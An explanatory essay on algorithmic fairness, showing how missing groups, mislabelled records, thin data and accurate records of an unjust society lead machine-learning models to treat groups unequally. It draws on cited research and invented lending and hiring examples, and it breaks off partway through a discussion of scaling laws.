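# How biased data makes biased AI: missing groups, skewed samples and accurate records of an unjust society

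## How an AI system comes to depend on its data

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use learn their behaviour from examples. To build a system that recognises faces or scores loan applications, developers collect many past cases and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match those cases, rather than writing the rules themselves. This method, called machine learning, makes a system depend so closely on its data that a fault in the data can lead it to treat a whole group of people unfairly.

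People often blame such failures on "biased data", which can mean more than one thing. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) separates statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, the unjust social arrangements that data reflects even when it is accurate. Knowing how developers fit a model, and who makes the decisions along the way, helps explain how either kind of bias reaches a finished product.

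### Fitting a model to examples

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) explains machine learning with the example of a bank that wants software to assess loan applications. The bank starts from records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are measured characteristics of the person such as income, occupation and debt history. It also contains a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict, which here is whether the person paid the loan back. The model is a formula that turns features into a prediction, using adjustable numbers called weights that determine how much each feature counts. A simple scoring formula may have a dozen weights, while a large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, has billions.

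Training begins with weights that mean nothing in particular. The procedure feeds in one borrower's features, compares the model's prediction with the label, and computes a penalty that grows with the size of the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and goes on to the next borrower. In symbols, if the data set has n examples with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, training searches for the function f that minimises the average penalty J:

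(1/n) · Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This expression averages over the examples in the data set, so a group that rarely appears there adds few terms and has little effect on the weights. The recorded label is the only standard of correctness, so a prediction that repeats a wrong label incurs no penalty.

A model that reproduces its own examples may still fail on new ones, so developers hold some examples back to test it. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, a team with 1,000 records might use 600 as the training set, 100 to compare versions of the model, and 300 as the test set, which nobody touches until the end. Performance on the test set shows how well the model handles new cases, provided that they come from the same source as the test set. When the training and test sets are drawn from the same records, a group missing from those records is missing from both sets, and the model is trained and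 tested on labels with the same kinds of mistakes.

The bank's model is a classifier, which predicts one outcome for one purpose. Developers instead begin training a large language model by hiding words in ordinary text and having it supply them. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) identify this method as the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. The hidden word is the label, so nobody has to write labels by hand, and whoever chooses the text also chooses the answers the model is trained to give.

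### Who decides what

The AI value chain is the set of stages and parties that turn data into a working AI product. The parties include data sources, annotators (people who write labels), model developers, companies that adapt a model to a new use, and deployers, who put the product to work. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted the links between such parties from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, investors, annotation firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, and model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Many hold several roles at once.

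For a classifier, the chain can be short. In the bank's case, it begins when management frames the task, before anyone works with data. Mitchell and colleagues break this step into a goal (such as profit), a set of available decisions, and a population. If the only available decisions are to grant or refuse a loan, the bank won't consider a longer loan at lower interest, however good the model is. The target population is the people on whom the bank will use the system, in this case its future applicants.

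Next, the bank's data team gathers records, buys them or uses an existing data set. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines data collection as making choices about how to sample, label and link data, "or implicitly accepting previously made choices". In everyday practice, teams often accept earlier choices. Labels for loans come from the bank's own accounts. For other tasks, someone has to produce the labels, such as a recruiter who rates job candidates. The team then filters the data, fills in missing credit histories and merges detailed occupations into broader categories.

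The developer, which may be the bank or a supplier, trains and tests the model. The model produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the bank lends. Loan officers then use the system, and the people who apply may differ from those in the old records. Finally, this year's loans become next year's training examples. The bank learns much less from its refusals. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank cannot know whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

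Wang and colleagues describe this kind of chain as tightly integrated. The developer and the deployer often build the system together and know from the start what it is for. If something is wrong with the sample or the labels, the people who could fix it are usually easy to reach.

A large language model involves more data sets and more parties. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published every training stage of its model family Olmo 3, and at each stage the team decided which data to include and in what proportion. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) for the main training run from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. They then used a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers, followed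 by a set of long documents. Later stages used examples of good responses, pairs of better and worse responses, and problems for training by trial and reward.

The raw text for large language models comes largely from the web, and most developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the archive leans heavily towards English and is not a random sample of the internet.

 

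Developers then filter this text, and the choice of filter affects groups unequally. One common filter keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, which favours standard American English in a neutral register and tends to discard minority dialects. Another removes any passage containing a word from a blocklist. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. Two annotators who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure is rough because the sample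 deliberately over-represented cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

Annotators add human labels later, by comparing two responses and marking the better one. These groups of annotators can be very small or very lopsided. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Peking University hired 28 annotators for one widely known data set. Another, OpenAssistant Conversations, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers; 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

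The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how other companies may then adapt the model with their own data and build it into products, while developers collect feedback from users for the next update. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, model providers generally have more technical expertise, while the companies downstream are better placed to understand the context of use. For example, a hospital that deploys a chatbot knows its patients, but the developer who chose the training text could not have had them in mind.

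### Measuring how a model treats two groups

An evaluator counts a model's mistakes separately for each group to find out whether it serves one worse than another. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment. A false negative is an applicant the model rejects who would have repaid, and the false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers it rejects. A false positive is an applicant the model approves who would not repay, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters it approves. The numbers below are invented.

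| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Would repay | 800 | 120 |
| Base rate | 80% | 60% |
| Would repay, but refused | 80 | 36 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| Would default, but approved | 40 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The model is right about 1,028 of the 1,200 applicants across both groups, or 86%, but a creditworthy applicant from group B is three times as likely to be refused as one from group A. The overall accuracy obscures this difference because only a sixth of the applicants are from group B. Applicants will care most about false negatives and the bank about false positives, so a bank that checked only its own losses would see no sign of a problem between the groups.

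The model's errors explain only part of the gap in approval rates. The model approves 76% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 26 percentage points. A model that made no mistakes would approve 80% and 60%, leaving a gap of 20 points. Whether that remaining gap is acceptable depends on why the groups differ in repayment, which the table does not show. The table also assumes that someone knows who would have repaid, while real evaluators have only the recorded labels.

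A refused loan is a harm of allocation, in which a person or group goes without a resource or an opportunity. A harm of representation occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses money or a job. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when users search for African American names. The stereotype is harmful in itself, and it also causes a harm of allocation if it leads lenders to turn applicants away.

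### Two engineers and one remedy

The same version of the paper opens with a hypothetical story about two colleagues. The first is building a system that detects smiles in photographs, and she notices that its false negative rate is higher for women, meaning that it misses a larger share of their smiles than of men's. She spends a week gathering extra photographs of women, until they make up half of the data set. After she retrains the model, it gets better at detecting women's smiles.

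Her co-worker wants to predict which new job candidates are suitable, using a data set of candidates who were each rated by a person. His model is much less likely to select women than men. Encouraged by his colleague's success, he collects rated files on many more women and retrains the model, but its behavior doesn't change.

In the later version of the paper, Suresh and Guttag replaced the smile detector with a model that detects heart attacks from hospital records. It misses more cases in women until the researcher adds records of more women who had heart attacks. The hiring model stays in the story. In both versions, each colleague finds that a model works less well for women and adds more women to its data, which improves the detector but not the hiring model.

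## Two meanings of "biased data"

Both engineers' data misrepresented the world. The smile detector's photographs included too few women, and the hiring model's ratings undervalued women. A third engineer could have complete records and fair ratings and still build a model that rejects most women, if colleges had long kept women out of the courses the job requires. Adding more women to that data set or rating them more carefully would not stop the model from rejecting most of them.

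Mitchell and colleagues distinguish between statistical and societal bias. Statistical bias is a gap between the world as it is and the data, while societal bias is an earlier gap, between the world as it should be and the world as it is. The missing photographs and the unfair ratings are statistical bias, and the closed courses are societal bias.

Statistical bias can enter through sampling, when the people in the data do not represent the target population. It can also enter through measurement, when the data cover the right people but the records are less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, lenders' files on past loans may cover only formal banks and so understate how reliably immigrants who borrowed informally have repaid. Statisticians usually apply the word "bias" to a method of estimation rather than to data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that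 they mean the error that using such data introduces into estimates.

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates the two gaps with redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages in certain neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. Redlining changed where people live and in what conditions, so even a faultless housing register contains societal bias. If the register describes one group's housing less reliably than another's, it has statistical bias too.

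The same cause can produce both kinds of bias. A racist policing system is unjust, and it also makes arrest records a distorted measure of crime, because officers arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct.

### How the distinction developed

The idea is older than this wording. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) cites a 1996 article by Friedman and Nissenbaum for both the notion of societal bias and a definition of bias based on fairness. Under that definition, any tendency that people judge unfair is a bias, so a perfectly accurate system can be biased.

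Legal scholars took up the subject twenty years later, when Barocas and Selbst published a 2016 article on how data mining can harm groups that discrimination law protects. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the causes they identified, including biased inputs, measurement errors, missing variables, and criteria that also serve as proxies for group membership.

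According to Katyal, the AI Now Institute's first report, published in 2016, traced bias in data to two causes. One is internal to data collection, as when a poor method gives an inaccurate picture of reality. The other is external, and arises when the subject matter itself reflects structural discrimination. The report's example is a data set on job promotions from an industry that systematically promoted men instead of women. Cleaning the data or improving the method can often reduce internal bias. Reducing external bias may require changes with political consequences, because the bias comes from how the industry works.

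Researchers still conflate the two meanings. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a recent classification of biases in AI design, defines "biased data" as data containing patterns that do not exist in the real system it describes. It lists both sampling imbalances and historical inequities as sources of such patterns. Sampling imbalances fit the definition, but inequities that persist today do not, because the patterns they leave in the data also exist in the real system.

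### Sampling and measurement as separate steps

Suresh and Guttag write the making of a data set as a series of functions, which shows why a remedy for one fault can leave another untouched. Let X stand for people's true features and Y for their true labels, across a whole population of N people. A sampling function s picks out n of them. A function r then turns each person's true features into recorded ones, X̂, and a function t turns each true label into a recorded one, Ŷ:

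(X, Y) for N people → s → (X, Y) for n people → r and t → (X̂, Ŷ) → training → f̂

The developer wants to learn f, the relation between X and Y, but training produces f̂, the relation between X̂ and Ŷ. In the hiring story, Y is whether a candidate would do the job well and Ŷ is the rating a person gave, so t is the rater.

Everyone selected by s then passes through r and t. If raters mark down 40% of the suitable women, they do so whether the sample has 1,000 people or 100,000, and the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. This is why the second engineer's extra files had no effect. Work on r and t can't fix a fault in s either, because better ratings do nothing for women who never entered the data. Suresh and Guttag add that anyone who repairs a data set by changing s is assuming, usually without stating it, that r and t are close to the identity function,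 which returns its input unchanged.

They also assign historical bias, their name for societal bias, to r and t. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which historical bias persists even when sampling and measurement are perfect. If measurement is perfect, r and t alter nothing, so the injustice must already be present in X and Y. Historical bias can belong to r and t only if X and Y stand for what people's features and outcomes would have been in a just world. Their practical conclusion holds under either interpretation of X and Y, because further samples from an unequal society will still record the inequality.

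### From potential to ability to record

A second formal account starts with the individual. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes a construct space from an observed space. The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to base a decision on, such as an applicant's intelligence or knowledge of a job, which nobody can see directly. The observed space holds what someone measures, such as an IQ score or years of experience. An observation process links the two by producing a record of each person.

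Each space comes with a distance that expresses how much two people differ for the purpose at hand. This allows Friedler and colleagues to state precisely two assumptions that people often make without noticing:

- "What you see is what you get" holds that the two spaces nearly coincide. For any two people, the difference between their records is within some small amount ε of the difference between their true qualities.
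- "We're all equal" holds that groups nearly coincide within the construct space. The distance between any two groups' distributions of true qualities is smaller than ε. The measure here is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Data alone cannot confirm either assumption, because both concern a space that nobody observes. Yet the two assumptions lead to different policies. If records are faithful, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. If groups are equal in ability but their records differ, the measurement itself has created the difference, which Friedler and colleagues call structural bias. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American candidates. Giving the groups similar outcomes avoids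 discrimination if they are equal in ability, but disadvantages the group that performs better if they are not.

"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups differ today but a decision-maker should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from circumstances such as poor local schools. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates them again by adding an earlier stage, the potential space, which represents what people could have become given their endowments at birth. Schools, family money and connections turn potential into actual ability, and the paper calls the resulting inequalities "life's bias". For instance, two groups might be born with the same potential to become good sales staff. If members of one group have less money and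 take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, the groups will differ in real skill by the time they apply, and accurate CVs will show the difference. Someone can therefore believe that groups are equal in potential without believing they are equal in present ability.

Hertweck and colleagues warn against equating life's bias with societal bias. Unlike potential, which is a descriptive idea, the world as it should be is a moral idea, and Mitchell and colleagues never define it. Suppose a genetic disease is more common in one population, and a health service spends more on detecting and treating it there. This is life's bias, because the service treats groups differently in a way that changes how their lives go, but many people would consider it just. Whether an inequality belongs in the societal gap depends on a theory of justice as well as on the facts.

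None of these accounts covers every step. Suresh and Guttag include a sampling function but no step for how people came to have their present qualities. Friedler and colleagues and Hertweck and colleagues trace how each person is recorded, so they have no separate step for people who were never recorded. A group can lose out at any step in the sequence these accounts form together, in which potential becomes ability, some people enter the data, and someone records them.

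### Three histories of one table

Suppose an employer's data shows 50% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified for a job. Each group has 1,000 members, and the records for A are complete and correct. In this invented example, three different histories could produce the 30% figure for B.

In one history, half of B's members are qualified, just as in A. All 500 unqualified members entered the data, but only 214 of the 500 qualified ones did, perhaps because the rest already had good jobs and never applied. The data therefore contains 214 qualified people out of 714.

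In another, all 1,000 members of B are in the data and half are again qualified, but assessors recorded 200 of those 500 as unqualified.

In the last case, the data included everyone and the assessors made no mistakes. Only 300 of B's members were qualified because B had worse schools than A. With schools as good as A's, 500 would have been qualified.

| | Missing people | Wrong labels | Unequal schooling |
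|---|---|---|---|
| B's members qualified today | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| B's members in the data | 714 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as qualified | 214 | 300 | 300 |
| Recorded share | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Where the loss occurred | Sampling (s) | Recording of labels (t) | Before data collection |
| Kind of bias | Statistical | Statistical | Societal |

A single formula covers all three. Let p be the share of B that is truly qualified, a the chance that a qualified member enters the data, b the chance that an unqualified member does, and m the share of qualified entrants whom assessors wrongly mark as unqualified. If assessors never make the opposite mistake, then:

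recorded share = p · a · (1 − m) / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

The recorded share is 30% when p = 0.5, a = 0.428, b = 1 and m = 0, which is the history with missing people. It is also 30% when p = 0.5, a = b = 1 and m = 0.4, the history with wrong labels, and when p = 0.3 with no errors at all. Causes can also combine to give 30%, as when schooling leaves 400 members qualified and assessors overlook 100 of them. The employer knows only the recorded share, not the values of p, a, b and m, so it needs evidence from outside the table to find out which history is true.

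If the employer gathers records on another 1,000 members of B in the same way as before, the share stays at about 30% in every case. Finding the 286 missing people raises it to 50% in the first case, but nobody is missing in the others. Reassessing the candidates raises it to 50% only where the labels were wrong. In the schooling case, neither measure changes the share, because 30% is correct.

The employer could bring the figure to 50% by discarding some of B's records. If the labels are wrong, that would mean keeping the 300 members recorded as qualified and a random 300 of the 700 recorded as unqualified. The share would then look right, but discarding records doesn't correct the labels on the rest. About 86 of the 300 people still recorded as unqualified would actually be qualified, and a model would still learn to reject people like them.

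The two assumptions of Friedler and colleagues give wrong numbers in different histories. An employer who believes that what you see is what you get will conclude that 300 of B's 1,000 members are qualified. This is 200 too low if people are missing or labels are wrong, but correct if schooling was unequal. An employer who believes that the groups are equal in present ability will conclude that 500 are qualified, which is correct in the first two histories but 200 too high in the third. A belief in equal potential is consistent with all three, but an employer can't use it to work out how many members of B could do the job now. Whether an employer should act on the 30% figure when it is accurate is a separate moral question.

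The same ambiguity arises in lending. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which records show women repaying loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more willing to let men pay late, so equally reliable women ended up with worse credit histories. Or women may really have more difficulty repaying because they are more often single parents.

Researchers who simulate biased data avoid the problem because they specify how the bias arises. In the simulation that Lee and colleagues use, historical bias shifts people's characteristics and outcomes, measurement bias distorts the recorded proxies for them, and representation bias changes who gets sampled. Setting the bias parameters to zero produces unbiased data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which builds on a similar data generator by Baumann and colleagues, points out that measurement bias and historical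 bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in that model. The generator keeps separate parameters for them only to show that the bias can come from different sources, such as poorer labels for one group or systemic bias in the past. *ProbLog4Fairness* merges the two when it generates data. This does no harm in a simulation, but an employer who did the same would not know whether to retrain the assessors or look for the cause in schooling.

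### What should a search for "CEO" show?

In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether image search results for "CEO" should reflect that number.

Suppose the search returns 100 pictures. If two show women, the results understate women's actual share, which is a statistical problem that better sampling could fix. If five do, the results match that share, but someone could still object that seeing 95 pictures of men teaches users, including girls thinking about careers, that running a company is a man's job. This is a harm of representation, and it arises here from results that accurately reflect an unequal world.

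Even the statistical question requires choosing which population the pictures should match. The 5% figure covers 500 large companies in one country, but "CEO" applies to the head of any company anywhere. The share also changes over time. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) gives a later figure of 8.1%, so results that were accurate in 2018 would by then have understated the share of women.

Suresh and Guttag think that a range of people, including those the results affect, should weigh the possible harms and decide whether the results should match at all, and that this decision may go against the data even when the data is perfect. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) cites Google's image search as a case where the norm is the world as it should be. *Representation Bias in Data* suggests more cautiously that the answer may depend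 on the application.

That caution seems right. A student who uses the search to find out what share of chief executives are women will be misinformed if the results overstate it, but a teacher looking for pictures for a careers lesson doesn't need the true proportion. The distinction makes it clear that collecting more photographs of chief executives cannot settle what share of the results should be women, though it doesn't supply a target. People who agree that 5% is too low may want half, the share of women among managers, or just enough women that nobody thinks the job is closed to them.

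### Can accurate data be biased?

A statistician may object that much of this misuses the word "bias". On this view, bias is a departure from the truth, so an accurate record has none, and calling it biased sends people looking for an error that isn't there. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026), which classifies faults in databases, gives an example that supports this view. Data sets on breast cancer contain far fewer men than women because far fewer men have the disease. No records are missing, and the imbalance may not be an error. The catalogue therefore treats bias as a sign of a possible problem, to be judged in context. It adds that developers should still address the imbalance if their task requires it, as building a tool to diagnose men presumably would.

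Part of this dispute is about what "bias" means. Zajko finds that writers on AI use the word for whatever is inaccurate and also for whatever is undesirable, often without defining it. This confusion contributed to an argument in 2020, after a system for sharpening low-resolution photographs turned non-white faces, including Barack Obama's, into white ones. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, commented that machine learning systems are biased when data is biased. Hundreds of people joined the argument, some defending this as a technical explanation and others accusing LeCun of ignoring scholars who had looked beyond the data. Zajko observes that they were working with very different ideas of bias.

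The statistician could say "unjust" instead of "biased" and lose nothing. But accurate data does not guarantee an unbiased model. As *Bias in Machine Learning* explains, most statistical tests for bias in a model treat the recorded labels as correct. If those labels are a bank's past lending decisions, and the bank discriminated, a model that copies the decisions perfectly will pass. Passing shows only that the model is exactly as biased as the bank was. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point by imagining a perfect measure of crime. Its data would be free of statistical bias but not moral bias, because crime rates themselves reflect an unjust society.

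The statistician has a good point about the word, since "biased data" suggests a fault that a technician could clean away. Zajko reaches a similar view from a very different starting point. He argues that talk of removing bias directs attention to disadvantaged groups and away from the arrangements that keep others advantaged, and that people who talk this way never say what should replace those arrangements. He would rather people discussed inequality and power directly and decided what kind of society they want.

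### Who defines the world as it is?

A deeper objection is that both gaps are defined by reference to the world as it is, which can't simply be observed. Mitchell and colleagues partly concede this when they list the definition of crime among the ways crime rates reflect societal bias. Legislators decide which acts are crimes, so even a perfect count of crimes reflects their decisions. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) places bias in AI within a long history of injustice that comes from how people are counted, represented and classified.

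The problem extends to the columns of any table about people. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* notes that a categorical variable needs a codebook, a set of rules for assigning each case to a category, and that codebooks reflect particular perspectives. Zajko gives the example of software that classifies faces as male or female. Checking whether it is equally accurate for men and women assumes that everyone belongs to one of two groups and that appearance reveals which. Not all human bodies fit that division, and doctors have performed harmful, irreversible operations on people to make them fit. Racial categories likewise vary with history and culture.

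Some definitions are openly moral choices. Mitchell and colleagues mention that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Dropping it makes the report less complete, but reflects a decision about how long a past failure should count against someone.

The best reply is that the distinction works once people have said what they are trying to measure. In the AI Now report's promotions example, if "promoted" stands for "good at the job", then the records of an industry that passed over capable women contain wrong labels, and the bias is statistical. If the aim is to predict who will get promoted, the same records are accurate, and the bias is societal. "Qualified" works the same way in the example of groups A and B. If 500 members of B can do the job but only 300 hold the degree that the employer asks for, the 30% figure is accurate as a measure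 of degrees but too low as a measure of ability.

The distinction between the two gaps therefore depends on the definition, and whoever chooses it can make a measurement problem look like a fact about the world. If an employer defines "qualified" as holding the degree, for example, labeling a capable applicant without it "unqualified" no longer counts as an error. Settling on a definition still leaves factual questions, such as whether the data omits people who meet it. But if the codebook has no category for someone, neither a larger sample nor a more careful assessor can record that person correctly until someone rewrites the codebook.

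## Groups that are missing or thin in the data

Accurate records with sensible categories can still have two kinds of gap. They may include too few members of a group for a model to learn to serve them well, or they may include everyone but hold too little information about the members of some group.

A sample is skewed when a group's share of the data differs from its share of the target population, but even a proportional sample can have data gaps. *Representation Bias in Data* gives the example of a medical data set meant for adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A proportional sample of 1,000 adults includes 50 pregnant people. If one in ten of them is over 40, a model has only five cases of pregnancy after 40 to learn from. By contrast, a data set of ten million adults of whom only 1% are pregnant is badly skewed, but its 100,000 pregnant people are probably enough for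 most purposes.

### What counts as a representative sample?

People who worry about missing groups often ask for "representative" data. The table applies three common meanings of the word to a sample of 1,000 people from a population with a 5% minority.

| Meaning | Requirement | Minority members in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature | Each group has the same share as in the population | 50 |
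| Random draw | Everyone has the same chance of selection | Usually between 36 and 64 |
| Coverage | Every group appears, whatever its share | At least 1, and as many more as the developer chooses |

The first two meanings date from the start of survey sampling. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a partial survey could replace a full count. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote a critic who replied that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Kiaer wanted an "approximate miniature" of the country and tried two ways to get one. He selected some people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences could affect the choice. For another survey he used the census to choose districts that matched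 the country's industries and geography, then corrected the sample where its occupations were out of proportion.

According to Brewer, a historian of survey sampling, the International Statistical Institute accepted both random and deliberate selection in 1925. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, helped establish random selection as the better approach. Chasalow and Levy explain that Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method rather than to the sample. Under that usage, a statistician may sample a small group at well above its share of the population, as long as they know each person's chance of selection and account for it in the estimates.

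Calling data "representative" also leads people to trust it more than they should. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Helen and Robert Lynd chose the city partly for being "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they left Black residents out of their results. One of their tables shows how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, with a note that it includes no answers from Black pupils.

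AI researchers mostly mean coverage when they call data representative. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviewed 108 papers that introduced data sets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Of these papers, 61% appealed to coverage, 14% appealed to the idea of a miniature, and 9% asserted that their data was representative without giving a reason.

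When the size of a data set is fixed, adding people from a small group means including fewer from larger ones, so a sample with better coverage of small groups is a less accurate miniature of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the effects of this trade-off with census records of Californian workers. They trained models to predict income, using samples of about 31,000 people. The miniature sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, while the coverage sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. When tested on other Californians, models trained on the coverage sample had a squared error 5% higher than those trained on the miniature. They also had a gap about 40% smaller on a measure of how far predictions differed between White and Native American workers with the same income. Predictions for Native Americans didn't necessarily improve, since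 the gap can also shrink when predictions for the larger group get worse.

When they tried the models in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better than the miniature model in 41 of the 50. A miniature of California is a poor guide to states with a different population, and medical AI often depends on such a sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 review of American patient data used to train clinical models. Of the studies it examined, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. The review does not show whether the models made more mistakes in the missing states.

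### Noise, bias and variance

Why should a model make more mistakes about a group with few examples? Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, answer by splitting a group's average error into three parts:

error for group a = noise (Nₐ) + bias (Bₐ) + variance (Vₐ)

If we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, the models will disagree about some people. Their average prediction, or majority vote for yes-or-no answers, is called the main prediction.

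- Variance is the error that arises because individual models stray from the main prediction.
- Bias is the error that arises because the main prediction differs from the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features. Here the word describes a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, and not a fault in the data.
- Noise is the error that even the best prediction makes, because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

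For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, since a model that strays from a mistaken majority will sometimes be right. The gap between two groups then splits in the same way:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Having few examples of a group mainly raises the variance of estimates about it. Suppose that 80% of borrowers repay in both groups, A and B, and that a bank estimates each group's rate from a proportional sample of 950 members of A and 50 of B. The bank lends to a group only if its estimated rate is at least 75%. By chance alone, the estimate for B will fall below 75% in about 19% of such samples, while the estimate for A will almost never do so. A real model uses many features, which divides the 50 people into even smaller sets. A larger sample of B would make the estimate vary less.

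Chen and colleagues observed this in a standard data set of 32,561 Americans, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model wrongly placed 44.8% of high-earning women below the threshold, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men. The gap in this false negative rate shrank by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000. But the curves they fitted suggest that the gap would level off at about 4 percentage points, however many more people of the same kind they added, and that the gap in false positives, which were more common among men, would level off at about 8 points.

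Chen and colleagues set aside biased labels, which more examples would not correct, as in the hiring story.

### Thin credit files

More examples cannot reduce noise, such as the noise in thin credit files. A credit file is thin when it has few entries, usually because the person has rarely borrowed from a bank. Suppose again that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. This time the bank has as many past records as it needs, but A's members have long files and B's have thin ones.

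The long files let the bank sort A into 800 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 200 with a 20% chance. If it predicts that the first set will repay and the second won't, it makes 80 mistakes. The thin files look alike, so the bank knows only that each member of B has an 80% chance of repaying. Its best guess is that everyone in B will repay, which is wrong 200 times.

A cautious bank might lend only to people with at least an 85% chance of repaying. It would approve 800 members of A and refuse 40 others who would have repaid. It would refuse everyone in B, including the 800 who would have repaid. No one is missing from this invented data, the labels are correct, and the two groups are equally reliable. A million more thin files would only confirm the 80% figure. To work out who in B is likely to repay, the bank needs to know more about each of them, such as whether they pay their rent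 on time. Refusals also keep the files thin, because people who cannot borrow cannot build a record of repayment.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal errors for both unless it gets new information about people or makes less accurate predictions than it could for at least one group. Many technical methods for making models fair reduce accuracy in this way.

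The income data may contain a real case. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the rates were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing "manager" into narrower job categories could help. They did not test this, so the cause of the disparity has not been established.

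A group's size is also a poor guide to its error rate when the data are noisier for some groups than for others. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. Its error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, although almost the same share of each group died. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

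### How error falls as a group grows

A group also benefits from examples of other people, since much of what a model learns applies to everyone. A heart attack detector can learn from men's records what a normal heart rate is, even if it needs women's records to learn which symptoms women have. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this as a scaling law, a formula for how error changes with the amount of data:

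error for group g ≈ σ² · n_g⁻ᵖ + τ² · n⁻ᵠ + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The first term shrinks as the group's own examples increase, and the second shrinks as the whole data set grows. The exponents p and q set how quickly the two terms shrink, while σ and τ set how much each term matters for that group. The last term, δ, is the error that remains even with unlimited data. It consists of noise and any bias from using too simple a model.

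In the proportional sample of 950 and 50, n is the same for both groups, so only the first term reflects the difference in their sizes. If p is 0.5 and σ is the same for both, that term is √19, or about 4.4, times as large for the smaller group. Whether this matters depends on σ, which is zero if group membership makes no difference to the task, and the model can then learn everything it needs from people outside the group.

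Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of this law to five data sets by training models on many different mixtures of two groups. The results varied widely:

- In a task that asked whether photographs showed something that travels by air or by land, the groups were animals and vehicles. Nearly all the improvement for each group came from its own examples. By the fitted curve, halving this part of the error for animals takes about 4.4 times as many pictures of animals.
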